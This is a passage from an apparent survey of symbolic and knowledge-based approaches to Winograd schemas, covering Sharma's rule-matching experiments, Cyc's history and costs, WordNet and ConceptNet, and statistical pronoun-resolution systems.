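The experiments with hand-written rules also avoid what Bennett considers the critical problem, which is choosing the principle that applies. Sharma's program receives one sentence and one rule, and the author has already chosen the rule to fit. A sensible rule written for another sentence can lead it astray. People sometimes lift others who are weak, as nurses do, so an author might add:

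```
IF    person1 lifts person2 because person3 is weak
THEN  person2 is the same as person3
```

This rule's graph also matches part of the graph of "The man could not lift his son because he was so weak." The program allows extra words such as "could" and "not", so it would wrongly conclude that the son is the weak one. In the sentence's graph, "not" is an ordinary node attached to "lift", and none of the four steps treats it as a negation. Nouns can cause a similar error because they match by broad class alone. If "permit" and "certificate" belong to the same class, a rule about refusing a permit can match a sentence about refusing a certificate.

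A system that stored both lifting rules would get two different answers and need a way to choose between them. Hong and Bennett, who reused Sharma's reasoning rules for sentences about thanking, compare each sentence with every principle they have written and can get one answer, several or none. Sharma's system uses answer set programming to search for a match but not to handle exceptions in the knowledge, although it can do both. The solver treats the knowledge as data to compare with the sentence, so a rule has no place for a condition like "unless he was wearing a protective vest".

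### The 51 problems that did not fit the form

Sharma left out 26 problems because they require several pieces of knowledge. In one, Mary tucks her daughter Anne into bed so that "she" can work. Sharma (2019), in *Towards Understanding Natural Language*, the doctoral thesis that describes the system more fully, breaks the reasoning into three links:

1. If someone tucks a person into bed, that person may fall asleep.
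2. If a person's daughter is asleep, the daughter may not disturb that person.
3. A person whom nobody disturbs may be able to work.

None of these links matches the sentence's graph, because the program requires a partner for every word in the rule and the sentence does not mention sleeping or disturbing. The program also cannot use the conclusion of one link as the starting point of another. The problem in which Tom throws his schoolbag down to Ray belongs to the same group. In the version with "bottom", the program would have to infer that whoever reached the bottom of the stairs is at the bottom, and then that people throw things down to someone at the bottom. The thesis offers only a proof of concept for combining rules in this way and leaves the rest to future work.

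The number of problems that need several pieces of knowledge depends partly on how much an author is willing to put into each piece. The IF–THEN form allows the rule that if person1 tucks person2 into bed so that person3 can work, then person1 is the same as person3. This rule would match Mary's sentence and skip all three links. Sharma's thesis similarly resolves "they feared violence" in the councilmen problem with the single statement that a group's fear of violence may cause it to refuse a permit, while Bennett needed a chain of principles and several assumed identities to explain why. The 240 problems are therefore those for which Sharma found a one-step rule reasonable, and some of them take several steps when someone spells out the reasoning.

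The other 25 problems require a judgment about which of two statements is more likely. In one, Sam tries to paint shepherds with sheep, "but they ended up looking more like dogs" ("golfers" in the twin sentence). No event in the first clause causes or prevents the resemblance. To resolve "they", a reader needs to know that a badly painted sheep is more likely to look like a dog than a badly painted shepherd is, and this comparison does not fit the IF–THEN form.

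The thesis tries a different method on the 26 such problems it counts. A person writes down the more likely statement, here "sheep look like dogs". The program makes two versions of the sentence by replacing "they" with each candidate. A neural network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another then scores how well each version supports the written statement. In the sentence about dogs, the version with "sheep" scored 75.4% and the one with "shepherds" 58.3%. In the sentence about golfers, "shepherds" scored 94.9% and "sheep" 90.1%. The method got 17 of the 26 right, and random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. This is a weak result, because the person's statement already names the right candidate, and the network only had to favor the version of the sentence that contained it.

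### Translating the sentences by program

For the second experiment, Sharma wrote rules in English for the 240 problems and had K-Parser turn both the sentences and the rules into graphs. K-Parser is a semantic parser, a program that translates a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning. Sharma, Vo and colleagues, in *Towards Addressing the Winograd Schema Challenge*, had introduced it in 2015 and explained how it builds a graph:

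1. An existing program, the Stanford Dependency Parser, works out the grammar of the sentence, for instance that "man" is the subject of "lift".
2. K-Parser translates grammatical relations into relations of meaning. A subject becomes an agent, and "because" becomes a causal link between two events. A trained classifier chooses among the senses of prepositions.
3. It gives each word its classes, using WordNet and a program that chooses between the senses of a word.
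4. It uses the classes to correct the relations. In "his son" the grammar suggests possession, but one person cannot possess another, so K-Parser changes the relation to "related to".
5. It adds further information about the roles that people and things play in each event.

K-Parser made mistakes at several of these stages. When Sharma and colleagues compared its graphs of Winograd sentences with graphs they had drawn by hand, they counted the share of the correct items that K-Parser had found and labeled correctly:

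| Item | Share found |
|---|---|
| People and things | 96% |
| Events | 92% |
| Relations between an event and its participants | 89% |
| Relations between two events | 79% |
| Classes of words | 79% |

These figures are respectable for a parser, but a rule matches only if every part of it has a counterpart in the parsed sentence, so a single error can prevent an answer. If K-Parser mistakes "lift" for a noun, the word gets the wrong class and loses its agent, and the rule about lifting no longer matches. If errors occurred at random at the rates in the table, K-Parser would find all three of the causal link, the agent and the recipient in the lifting sentence only about 63% of the time.

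In the 2019 experiment the system did better, answering 200 of the 240 problems (83%). Sharma attributes the 40 unanswered problems to errors in grammar and in recognizing parts of speech. The system may have done better partly because Sharma had improved K-Parser in the meantime. The design of the experiment also helped, because the program only checks that the two graphs agree, even if both are wrong. Each rule has almost the same wording as its sentence, so K-Parser may make the same mistake in both, and the match will still succeed. Such mistakes would be less likely to cancel out if the rules had been written for other sentences. The 40 unanswered problems are therefore probably a low estimate of how many a system with a general store of knowledge would lose to translation errors.

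### Collecting the rules by program

In the third experiment, software also produced the rules for the problems that K-Parser could translate. As in Sharma and colleagues' 2015 system, the method was to search the web for a sentence that describes a similar event without the ambiguity, such as "She could not lift him because she is weak." The repeated "she" shows that the weak person is the one who could not lift, and a program turns the sentence into the rule about person1 and person2. This produced usable rules for 120 problems, all of which the system answered correctly. Guessing on the other 171 would have given it an expected score of about 71% on the whole collection.

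That figure would overstate the system's performance, because the process was not fully automatic. Sharma explains in the thesis that limited access to a search engine meant writing the queries and collecting the sentences by hand. A person can skip unsuitable sentences that a program would accept. But Sharma also blames the limited access for the fact that only 120 problems had sentences, so better access might have raised that number. The experiment doesn't establish how much of the missing knowledge was absent from the web and how much Sharma could not look up.

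The system's success also varied with the kind of knowledge a problem required. The thesis sorts the 240 problems into ten kinds, according to whether the rule connects actions or properties and whether one causes, prevents, follows or accompanies the other. In 68 problems one property causes another, as when Amy's parents are unhappy because she and Sam are fifteen and in love. The system answered 59 of these but only 61 of the remaining 172, including 17 of the 58 in which one action causes another, the group that contains the councilmen problem.

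Later reviews give different figures from Sharma's for the same experiments. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Kocijan and colleagues, reports that the algorithm solves 84.2% of WSC285 when people do the translation and supply the knowledge, and fewer than 50% when K-Parser processes the data. The counts behind these figures are in an earlier survey, *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020), which reports 240 correct answers out of 285 (84.2%), and 120 (42%) when the system uses K-Parser and a search engine. Sharma's percentages are slightly lower because the collection in the experiments had 291 problems. If any of the 240 correct answers were to the six extra problems, 84.2% is a little too high.

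The larger difference is that the wording in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* suggests K-Parser alone brought the system below 50%. But with K-Parser and hand-written rules, the system still answered 200 problems, which is 69% of Sharma's collection and 70% of 285. It fell below half only when the rules also had to come from text. By Sharma's counts, the system lost twice as many problems from collecting rules as from translating the sentences.

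## Knowledge bases built by hand: Cyc, WordNet and ConceptNet

Sharma either wrote a rule for each problem or looked for one on the web. Another option was to take the rules from a general knowledge base, several of which existed when Levesque proposed his challenge. Cyc is a collection of commonsense statements that paid staff have been writing in a logical language since 1984. WordNet is a dictionary that records how words are related. ConceptNet is a network of short statements that began with contributions from volunteers.

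### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, started Cyc after two of his programs had failed in the same way. Yuxi Liu (2025) describes both in a history of the project pieced together from talks, news reports and deleted web pages. The first, AM, Lenat's doctoral project of 1976, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It found the prime numbers and then ran out of worthwhile things to try. The second, EURISKO, could also revise its own rules, but it eventually ran out of things to try too. Lenat concluded that a program needs a broad stock of ordinary knowledge before it can learn much by itself.

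In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) argued for the project with a pair of sentences very close to Winograd's, in which the police arrest the demonstrators because "they" feared or advocated violence. Lenat wrote that statistics about words do not settle who "they" are, but that the question is trivial for a system that already has a few facts about police and demonstrators. Levesque made the same core argument 16 years later. Bennett's struggle with the councilmen suggests that "trivial" was optimistic. Lenat also argued that a program can't understand text without common sense, and can't pick up common sense by reading until it understands text. Lenat thought the only solution was for people to write the first million axioms by hand.

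The axioms were to be things no textbook mentions. You have to be awake to eat. Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Cyc's staff wrote them in a language called CycL, and some simple entries, adapted from Liu's examples, look like this:

```
(#$genls #$Dog #$Mammal)
(#$implies (#$isa ?X #$Human) (#$Mortal ?X))

(#$isa #$Event123 #$Event)
(#$Sender #$Event123 #$John)
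(#$Receiver #$Event123 #$Mary)
(#$GivenObject #$Event123 #$Book134)
```

The first line means that all dogs are mammals, and the second that anything human is mortal, with `?X` as a variable. The last four lines together mean that John gave Mary a book. They give the event its own name, so an author can add the date or place later without changing the existing lines. K-Parser's graphs represent events in much the same way, with agents and recipients.

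Most such statements have exceptions. You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery, and in total darkness you can see neither. In Cyc, every assertion belongs to at least one context, also called a microtheory, which lists the assumptions under which its assertions hold. An everyday context might assume that there is enough light and that the people involved are healthy. To use an assertion from one context in another, the system has to bring along any assumptions the two don't share. Contexts save some of the work of writing default rules, because an author can write "there is enough light" once for a whole context instead of adding it to every rule about seeing.

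Within a context, most Cyc assertions are true by default. Each one originally also had a number for how certain it was, but Lenat's team dropped the numbers because dozens of people were inventing them for hundreds of thousands of rules, and people who build such systems end up adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place so that one rule slightly overrides another. The team instead wrote further assertions, such as "A is less likely than B", and the system collected and compared the arguments for and against a conclusion. Hobbs's group and Hofford could work with hand-set numbers because they had far fewer rules to balance.

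### What Cyc cost

Published figures for Cyc come from different people and don't always agree. PlanetKR's *Douglas B. Lenat*, an obituary sent to a mailing list for knowledge representation researchers, gives the totals at the end of Lenat's life.

| Date | Size | Labor or money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 (plan) | 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 1993, about 50,000 concepts | 150 person-years | Liu |
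| 1995 | About 1 million hand-written axioms, 100,000 concepts | 100 person-years | Lenat |
| 2001–2002 | 1.5 million assertions | $60 million so far | Liu |
| 2022 | 30 million assertions | $200 million, 2,000 person-years | Liu |
| 2023 | More than 25 million rules | More than 2,000 person-years | PlanetKR |

Cycorp, the company Lenat formed in 1995 to continue the work, puts spending in the first decade alone at $100 million. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Liu finds that labor consistently cost about $100,000 per person-year, so the 100 person-years of 1995 come to about $10 million. The total for 2002 is also well below Cycorp's figure.

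If 2,000 person-years produced 25 million rules, each took about ten minutes on average. But Lenat's team estimated about 80 minutes per rule, including getting the knowledge from people, testing and debugging. Either software generated many of the entries, or most are much simpler than the rules a schema needs, like Lenat's example "Surgeons are doctors".

In 2016 Lenat declared Cyc more or less done, as MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported, and Cycorp turned to selling the system to companies. Around the same time it removed most of its documentation from the web. It ended OpenCyc, a free subset it had offered since 2001, in 2017, and ResearchCyc, a larger version for academics, in about 2019. Outsiders can therefore no longer download a version of Cyc from Cycorp and test it on schemas like the one about the trophy and the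 suitcase. Lenat died in 2023, but Cycorp still operates. Liu describes the company as financially stable, but finds that its known products do what ordinary database and expert-system software does, and that as of 2025 there was no sign of Cyc learning by itself.

### WordNet and ConceptNet

The psychologist George Miller started WordNet at Princeton in 1985, and trained editors compiled it over the following decades. An entry is a set of words with the same meaning, a short definition, and links to other sets. The set for "shelf" links upward to "support", and from there through "artifact" to "physical object". Other links connect parts to wholes and words to their opposites. Version 3.0, from 2006, has about 117,000 sets. Most links between nouns mean "is a kind of", so WordNet could supply the line in the trophy derivation stating that suitcases are physical objects.

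ConceptNet came out of Open Mind Common Sense, a website that Push Singh and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab opened around 2000. Anyone could type in a statement that seemed obvious, often by filling a gap in a template such as "A knife is used for ___". By 2004 more than 14,000 people had contributed 700,000 sentences, and software had turned these into 1.6 million links between short phrases:

```
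knife     –UsedFor→      cutting
plate     –AtLocation→   kitchen
exercise  –Causes→       sweating
```

Volunteers need no training in logic to write such entries, and the labor costs almost nothing. The 2017 version of ConceptNet had 21 million links in many languages, but 18 million of them came from Wiktionary, an online dictionary, so most of the growth consisted of facts about words. Even so, ConceptNet has more everyday knowledge than most free resources. Basile compares several collections in slides on how robots might recognize objects. ConceptNet records an object's type, function and usual location, while DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and BabelNet, which merges WordNet with Wikipedia, record only its type.

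### Looking up two schemas

Schüller and Kazmi (2015), in *Using semantic web resources for solving winograd schemas*, examined whether existing resources could replace hand-written background knowledge. They took the schema about the sculpture that rolls off the shelf and the one in which Pete envies Martin and one of them is very successful. They searched seven collections by hand: Wikidata, DBpedia, BabelNet, Freebase, WordNet, VerbNet (which groups verbs by how people use them) and the Component Library (general concepts for building knowledge bases).

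The searches found related knowledge, but Schüller and Kazmi concluded that it was hard to use, for three reasons. The collections mix entries for particular people, places and works with expert jargon and general concepts, so the few useful entries are hard to pick out. There were no good tools for marking up a sentence with the entries that apply to it. The collections also leave common sense implicit.

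Some of the knowledge in WordNet is only implicit. Its entry for "shelf", for example, defines a shelf as a support with a horizontal surface for holding objects. "Horizontal" is nearly the knowledge needed to resolve the sculpture schema, since a shelf that isn't level lacks a property that shelves are supposed to have. But the word appears in a definition written for human readers. A program can follow WordNet's links, but the links from "shelf" lead only to "support" and the broader categories above it. No link connects a surface that isn't level to things rolling off it.

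The envy schema is harder still, because a solver has to know that people envy others for having what they themselves want, and that success is something people want. VerbNet classes "envy" with verbs such as "admire" and distinguishes the one who feels from the one who prompts the feeling. A program can therefore use it to identify Pete as the envious one, which the sentence's grammar already makes clear, but not to connect envy with the success of the person envied. According to *Narrative Objects* (Pomarlan, 2022), VerbNet offers the roles in an event and the selectional restrictions on them. Levesque's fourth condition deliberately excludes every schema that selectional restrictions would solve, so the restrictions in VerbNet are no use for the test.

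Schüller and Kazmi looked at only two schemas and searched by hand. They were trying to use the resources and identified problems with them, but they did not measure how often a search would succeed.

### Passing markers through a graph

Fähndrich, Weber and Kanthak (2018), in *A Marker Passing Approach to Winograd Schemas*, had a program do the searching. It needs no rule that matches the sentence, only paths between words:

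1. For the words of the problem, the program pulls related facts out of WordNet, Wikidata, ConceptNet and similar sources.
2. It joins these facts with the grammar and meaning of the sentence in one graph.
3. It puts a number of markers on the pronoun.
4. In each step, the markers move along the links of the graph by rules that the researchers wrote.
5. After a fixed number of steps, the candidate with the most markers is the answer.

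The outcome depends on both the graph and the rules. In a made-up example, the text is "The fish ate the worm. It was tasty," and 12 markers start on "it". Suppose that each word divides its markers equally among the words it is linked to and never sends them back. The markers go to "tasty" and on to "food", which is linked to "eat" and also to "fish", because WordNet lists fish as a kind of food. So 6 markers go straight to the fish and 6 to "eat", which divides them between the fish and the worm. The fish ends up with 9 markers and the worm with 3, so the program wrongly picks the fish. It would need a rule that markers coming from "tasty" may pass through "eat" only to the thing eaten, and another that keeps them off the link between "food" and "fish". Fähndrich and colleagues do let markers carry information, so their movement can depend on more than the number of links, but somebody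 has to work out the reasoning in each such rule.

Kocijan and colleagues report in their survey that the system answered 74% of the pronoun disambiguation problems correctly. Fähndrich and colleagues report that their system beat the previous best by about 12%. This is a good result for a system without a trained language model, given that people score about 91% on such problems and guessing averages 44%. It is less clear how much the knowledge bases contributed, because the graph also contains the grammar of the sentence, and these problems have no twin sentences that would show whether a program benefits from word order.

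### How many schemas do the resources cover?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many schemas Cyc, WordNet or ConceptNet contains the knowledge to resolve. Coverage is also hard to define. WordNet contains some information relevant to the trophy schema but lacks the fact that decides it, and whether a general principle in Cyc covers a schema depends on how many steps of reasoning one allows.

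For Cyc there isn't even indirect evidence. Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, both sympathetic to the symbolic approach, reviewed the field in 2015 and found it very difficult for an outsider to tell what Cyc had achieved. In passages Liu quotes, they wrote that the project published "astonishingly little" in its first 15 years and that some organizations had evaluated it privately without releasing the results. They could not determine how much of Cyc dealt with common sense and how much with specialized applications. Liu adds that Cyc never took part in a public benchmark.

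Lenat continued to use ambiguous sentences to explain what Cyc was for. *The Voice of the Turtle*, his light-hearted 2008 article based on a talk about what had held AI back, includes one that *A Collection of Winograd Schemas* later adopted. Joe sees his brother skiing on television, "but the fool didn't recognize him". Here the fool is Joe. If the sentence ends "didn't have a coat on", the fool is the brother. The first ending requires knowing that a viewer can see a person on television but that person can't see the viewer, so only Joe could have recognized anyone. The second requires knowing that people ski in the cold and usually watch television indoors. The collection classes this as a schema only "in the broad sense", because the ambiguous phrase is a noun. It is a good example of knowledge that is too obvious to print, but Lenat offered it as an illustration, so it isn't evidence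 that Cyc could resolve it.

### There is too much to write

The simplest explanation for the shortfall is the size of the job, and the history of Lenat's targets supports it. The 1985 plan assumed about 50,000 concepts. A few years later, Lenat's team collected rough estimates of what a person knows, which came out near a million. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky got his by multiplying the 200,000 hours that a person is awake before the age of 21 by four new concepts an hour. In 1991 Lenat expected Cyc to start learning mainly by reading once it reached 10 million facts, in 1994 or 1995. In 2001 he put the number a typical person knows at 100 million and expected Cyc to reach it by 2007. By Liu's count, Cyc had 30 million in 2022, and the number was doubling about every six years.

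Lenat replied that counting assertions is misleading, because one good general statement replaces many particular ones. Cyc had about a thousand occupations. One assertion that occupations are mostly separate, together with a thousand entries such as "Masons are builders", replaces about a million assertions like "Doctors are rarely plumbers". He also pointed to reuse. Cycorp built a system for the Cleveland Clinic that answered doctors' questions about heart surgery. For this it added 120,000 assertions, about half a percent of the knowledge base. According to Lenat, 95% of the assertions the system used in its answers were already in Cyc.

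The occupations are a favorable case, though, since one rule fits all of them. As Bennett pointed out, the reasons for refusing someone a permit differ from the reasons for refusing a certificate, and no single rule covers both. The clinic's figure is better evidence for reuse, but it comes from Cyc's founder and concerns questions about a database in one specialty.

### People do not think to say what is obvious

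Another explanation is that much of the missing knowledge would be quick to write if anyone noticed it was missing. Tandon (2016), a doctoral thesis on collecting commonsense knowledge automatically, describes such knowledge as implicit and sparse, because people don't express the obvious. Lenat's team had planned to encode encyclopedia articles, but realized early on that they needed the knowledge the articles leave out because every reader already has it. Lenat called this the white space in documents.

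Common knowledge that people leave unstated is hard to notice, even when one is looking for it. Liu retells an incident in which Cyc concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after somebody melted it down. The knowledge base included the fact that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, and the system extended this to the statue. Nobody had thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape.

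To find such gaps, Lenat started from a short text and asked what a reader must know to follow it. One early text was "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." Understanding it requires knowledge of death, time and war, and of why a man might be sad when his old enemy dies. The team covered some 150 feet of wall with notes about such concepts. Open Mind Common Sense instead relied on thousands of volunteers, on the theory that one of them would think of what the others missed.

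Both methods find gaps only where somebody looks. Lenat was betting that this would be good enough because the gaps in one text would mostly be the gaps in the next. A set of sentences that Cyc's developers had not seen, such as the schemas, would have tested that bet.

There was also little demand for such knowledge among builders of other large collections. Slides from the SEMANTiCS (2019) conference list 2,197 papers from the main meetings on the Semantic Web, the effort to publish facts online in a form that programs can use. Of these, 516 dealt with linked data or knowledge graphs and 3 with common sense.

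### Links between concepts are not reasons

Even a very large knowledge base may hold the wrong kind of knowledge. Solving a schema usually requires knowing why somebody did something or what made something happen. In more than half of the 240 problems that Sharma's rules could solve, one property or action causes another. Facts about categories, such as "a shelf is a kind of support", do not help with these problems.

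ConceptNet does have links for causes and motives, but they connect phrases and have no place for the people involved. Suppose that it contained this entry:

```
success  –Causes→  envy
```

This entry is on the right topic for the schema about Pete and Martin, and a marker-passing program could use it to link the two clauses. But it doesn't specify whose success makes whom envious. To choose Martin, a program needs something closer to "if Y is successful, X may envy Y", where the same Y appears twice. The rule about lifting in Sharma's system used "person1" and "person2" for this purpose, and Kehler's axiom used x, y and z. One can add a convention that the successful person is the one envied, but it won't suit every entry, because "insult causes anger" is about two people and "guilt causes confession" is about only one.

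WordNet's builders never set out to record causes of this kind, so leaving them out was not a failure. ConceptNet's makers knowingly accepted the loose format so that people could contribute without training. In principle, the objection does not apply to Cyc, because CycL has variables and can express Kehler's axiom in a few lines. Davis and Marcus could not find out whether Cyc contains many rules like it.

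### Finding and combining what is there

Even when a knowledge base contains all the right facts, the system must still find the three or four that matter among millions and put them together. General-purpose logical inference is very slow at this, so Cyc's builders added special programs that each handled one type of question quickly. There were 2 in 1986, 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,000, and they worked on problems together by posting partial results for the others to use. The most general program was meant for whatever the others could not handle. By 2007 the team had noticed that Cyc ran faster without it, and in 2010 they switched it off.

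Lenat defended this as a deliberate trade-off. CycL can express beliefs about beliefs, statements about other statements and much else that people say every day, but no procedure can derive everything that follows in so expressive a language. Lenat's team kept the language and gave up completeness, the guarantee that the system will find every valid conclusion, to get answers in a reasonable time. This is a sensible choice for users who ask many similar questions, such as doctors at a clinic, because the builders can add a special program for each type of question. The approach is a bad fit for Winograd schemas because they were written to be unlike one another.

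Outsiders also found Cyc hard to use. A 2010 study of ResearchCyc by Jordi Conesa, Veda Storey and Vijayan Sugumaran, quoted by Liu, found more than 20,000 contexts, some of them 50 levels down in the hierarchy. Many also had a redundant link straight to the top, so users had to work out the real structure by hand. Someone trained on the system could take several minutes to choose the right context for a new piece of knowledge. Wolfram (2023), who founded a mathematical software company, admits in his admiring memoir *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that he never managed to use Cyc.

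Users who got past this still had to translate their questions into CycL. In a database on terrorism that Cycorp built in 2004, a person typed a question in English, the software offered possible pieces of a translation, and the person clicked on the ones they meant. A program taking the Winograd test has nobody to choose the right pieces, so it could make the kind of translation errors that kept Sharma's system from solving 40 problems.

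### Entries that contradict each other

Dozens of people have worked on Cyc for decades, so contradictions are certain. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a single one would make the whole knowledge base useless. Cyc uses defaults and contexts to prevent this. Assertions must agree within a context, but two contexts may disagree. Lenat compared the contexts to the plates in a suit of armor, each rigid and simple, with joints between them that let the whole suit bend.

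Some disagreements within Cyc are desirable. Botanists classify the banana as a berry, but most people would deny that it is one, and a system that reads ordinary English needs to know what most people think. Lenat therefore asked botanists on the staff to write down what non-botanists believe about plants. Cyc can hold both views by keeping them in separate contexts.

The drawback is that the system must work out which context a sentence belongs to. For a schema, this is another form of the problem of choosing the applicable rule, and a dozen words may provide little evidence. The large number of contexts that Conesa and colleagues found makes the choice harder. Lenat was relaxed about this sort of untidiness and liked to tell a story about a Japanese project similar to Cyc. Its knowledge base divided all things into those with souls and those without, and put large trees in the first group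 and small trees in the second, so "trees need water" had to be entered twice. Lenat concluded that a poor choice of categories makes a knowledge base longer but not wrong.

That holds only when authors enter a fact on both sides. If they enter it on one side, the system will be right about large trees and have no answer about small ones. A reader would never guess that the two cases differ, and a test on unseen sentences would be the quickest way to discover it.

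### Lenat's case for scale

Lenat defended Cyc by arguing that knowledge becomes useful only past a threshold. He often compared building the knowledge base to priming a pump. At first, people have to enter every fact. As the knowledge base grows, software can translate more and more English into CycL while people only correct it, and eventually the corrections become unnecessary. On this view, small systems were expected to fail, their brittleness was no evidence of how a system would behave above the threshold, and critics who judged Cyc by its early mistakes were judging an unfinished experiment.

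The argument has some merit. Learning does depend on prior knowledge, and the clinic's figure of 95% is what one would expect if general knowledge carried over between subjects. Lenat acknowledged in 1995 that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd had started with "little chance of success" and saw no alternative. On whether applications would really need Cyc, he wrote, "Nobody knows; the question will be settled empirically."

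Most of the later evidence went against Lenat. Between 1995 and 2022 the hand-built store grew about thirtyfold, to three times the size at which he had once expected Cyc to learn mainly by reading. Cyc did not reach that stage, and each time the date passed he named a larger number or a later year. A claim that can always be revised this way loses its value as a prediction. Liu concludes that the project failed. Wolfram calls it a magnificent experiment that showed the need to go beyond logic. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, doesn't expect anyone to use Cyc as it stands in place of a language model, but argues that somebody still has to get machines to represent common sense and reason about it, as Lenat tried to do.

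In *Doug Lenat, the Cyc Project, and Permion Inc*, Sowa (2026) recalls agreeing with Lenat on the fundamental issues. Since 2000, however, he and his colleague Arun Majumdar have built systems that put more emphasis on extracting knowledge from existing sources than on writing it by hand.

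## Rules collected automatically, and the 2016 contest

Several groups that took up Levesque's challenge tried to write programs that collected knowledge from text, instead of writing the knowledge by hand as Cyc's staff had. Some programs counted words and phrases. Others looked for sentences describing a situation similar to the one in the question, a method called knowledge hunting.

### Counting on the web

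Rahman and Ng (2012), in *Resolving Complex Cases of Definite Pronouns*, asked 30 undergraduates to write pairs of sentences in the style of Winograd schemas and kept 941 pairs. They used 70% of the pairs to train a program and the rest, 564 sentences, to test it.

The program draws on eight sources of evidence, and the easiest to understand is Google search. For "The knife sliced through the flesh because it was sharp," it searches for phrases such as "knife was sharp", "flesh was sharp", "sharp knife" and "sharp flesh". If one candidate gets at least 20% more results than the other, the program records a vote for it. This fails when the candidates are names, as in "John killed Jim, so he was arrested." The program then looks up "kill" in FrameNet, a database of situations and the roles people play in them, replaces John with "killer" and Jim with "victim", and searches again.

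Another source is similar to Schank and Abelson's scripts, but is not written by hand. In 2008 Nathanael Chambers and Dan Jurafsky had extracted from text "narrative chains," sets of events that tend to involve the same person. One chain links being punished with escaping, so in "Ed punished Tim because he tried to escape," the program counts a vote for "he" meaning Tim.

Rahman and Ng trained a ranker, a program that learned from the training sentences how much weight each kind of evidence deserves and then put the better-supported candidate first. It chose correctly in 73.05% of the test sentences. Stanford's general-purpose pronoun program, one of the best available, got 55.1% if half of the sentences it left open count as right. Rahman and Ng also retrained their ranker without each source in turn:

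| Source left out | What it contributes | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the training sentences | Which words and pairs of words go with which answer | 67.4% |
| Google | Which candidate the web describes in this way | 66.0% |
| Narrative chains | Which events usually involve the same person | 69.0% |
| Connectives | Which verbs and adjectives "because" and similar words often join | 71.3% |
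| Word sentiment, by rules | Whether each party comes off better or worse | 71.5% |
| Verb and noun counts | Which nouns usually do, or undergo, what a verb describes | 71.8% |
| FrameNet | Roles to search for in place of names | 72.2% |
| Word sentiment, learned | As above, from a trained program | 72.7% |

The figure for the words of the training sentences includes guesses on the 14.5% of sentences that the reduced program could not decide.

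No single source accounts for the result, but the importance of Google shows how these sentences differ from Levesque's. Rahman and Ng had not asked their students to make the sentences Google-proof. One of them, "Lions eat zebras because they are predators," can be resolved by comparing the counts for "lions are predators" and "zebras are predators," without the first half of the sentence. Used alone, the Google evidence gave an answer for only 40% of the test sentences, but 82% of those answers were right. Sharma and colleagues pointed out that if "predators" becomes "hungry", the same search gives no basis for choosing the lions, since zebras get hungry too. Rahman and Ng called their task a relaxed version of the challenge. Their 73% is a good result on a different and easier test, so it can't be compared with scores on WSC273.

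### Turning counts into constraints

*Solving Hard Coreference Problems* (Peng, Khashabi and Roth, 2015) raised the score on the same sentences to 76.76%. It used two kinds of statistics, called predicate schemas, collected from about four million news documents, Wikipedia, web searches and lists of positive and negative words. One kind records how often a noun goes with a verb, for instance that limbs bend more often than birds do. The other records which roles the same person tends to play in two events. In "Robert was robbed by Kevin, and he is arrested by police," it helps to know that a robber is more likely to be arrested than the person robbed, which ConceptNet's links can't express.

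To get the second kind of statistic, the program looks for two events within three sentences of each other that share a participant. It counts a participant as shared if the same noun appears in both, or if a person's name in one is followed by a suitable pronoun in the other. This method makes mistakes, but over millions of documents the right pattern should usually be more frequent.

Peng and colleagues turned the counts into constraints instead of giving them to a trained model as further evidence, as Rahman and Ng had. They argued that knowledge about a particular pair of verbs is strong evidence but comes up so rarely in training that a model never learns to give it much weight. Their method, integer linear programming, assigns a 0 or 1 to each possible link between a pronoun and an earlier noun phrase. Among the assignments that break no constraint, it looks for the one with the highest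 total score.

In "A bird perched on the limb and it bent," a trained model might score the link from "it" to the bird at 0.8 and the link to the limb at 0.5 (the numbers are invented), and so choose the bird. But if the text collection mentions limbs bending far more often than birds bending, the program adds a constraint that "it" can be linked to the bird only if it is also linked to the limb. Because another constraint allows each pronoun only one link, the bird is ruled out and the program chooses the limb. The program adds such a constraint only when the difference in counts exceeds a threshold, which Peng and colleagues tuned on separate sentences.

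Constraints also let one pronoun affect another. In "he asked him", "he" and "him" must refer to different people, so working out who one refers to can help identify the other.

Some sentences can't be resolved with either kind of statistic. In one, Lakshman asks Vivan to get him some ice cream because "he" was hot. The words "ask" and "hot" are too general to show who "he" is, since that depends on what Lakshman asked for and for whom. A later paper on another system puts the share of such sentences in the collection at 27%.

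### Searching for a similar sentence

Sharma and colleagues searched for whole sentences instead of counting word pairs such as "limb bends", and matched the sentences to the schema as graphs. For the schema about the man who could not lift his son, their program sent Google a query in which "could not lift", "because" and "weak" had to appear in that order, with anything in between. It repeated the search with synonyms, such as "raise" for "lift". If the sentences it found supported different answers, it chose the one with the most support.

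In 2015 they tried this on 71 of the 282 sentences then in the collection. They chose these because each required knowing either that one event causes another or that a person's trait explains an event. The program answered 53 of them and got 49 right, which is 69% of the subset and 92% of its answers. One of its four mistakes was on a sentence about Bob, who paid for Charlie's college education. To find out who is grateful, the program retrieved "I paid the price for my stupidity. How grateful I am." There, the person who pays is also the one who is grateful.

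According to Kocijan and colleagues, the system that scored 69% did no better than chance when Hongming Zhang and Yangqiu Song tested it in 2018 on a different subset of the collection.

Isaak and Michael (2016), in *Tackling the Winograd Schema Challenge Through Machine Logical Inferences*, wanted a program that could attempt every sentence. Their system, Wikisense, learns logical rules from a downloaded copy of Wikipedia. For "The cat caught the mouse because it was clever," it proceeds roughly as follows:

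1. It translates the first clause into logic: a cat, a mouse, and the cat catching the mouse.
2. It looks for up to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing "catch" and "clever", and uses synonyms if it finds too few.
3. It learns weighted rules from these sentences. One of them is that x is clever if x catches something, with a weight of 1.04. A rule applies when the weights of its satisfied conditions add up to at least 1.
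4. It applies the rules to the first clause. The cat catches something, so the cat is clever, and "it" is the cat.

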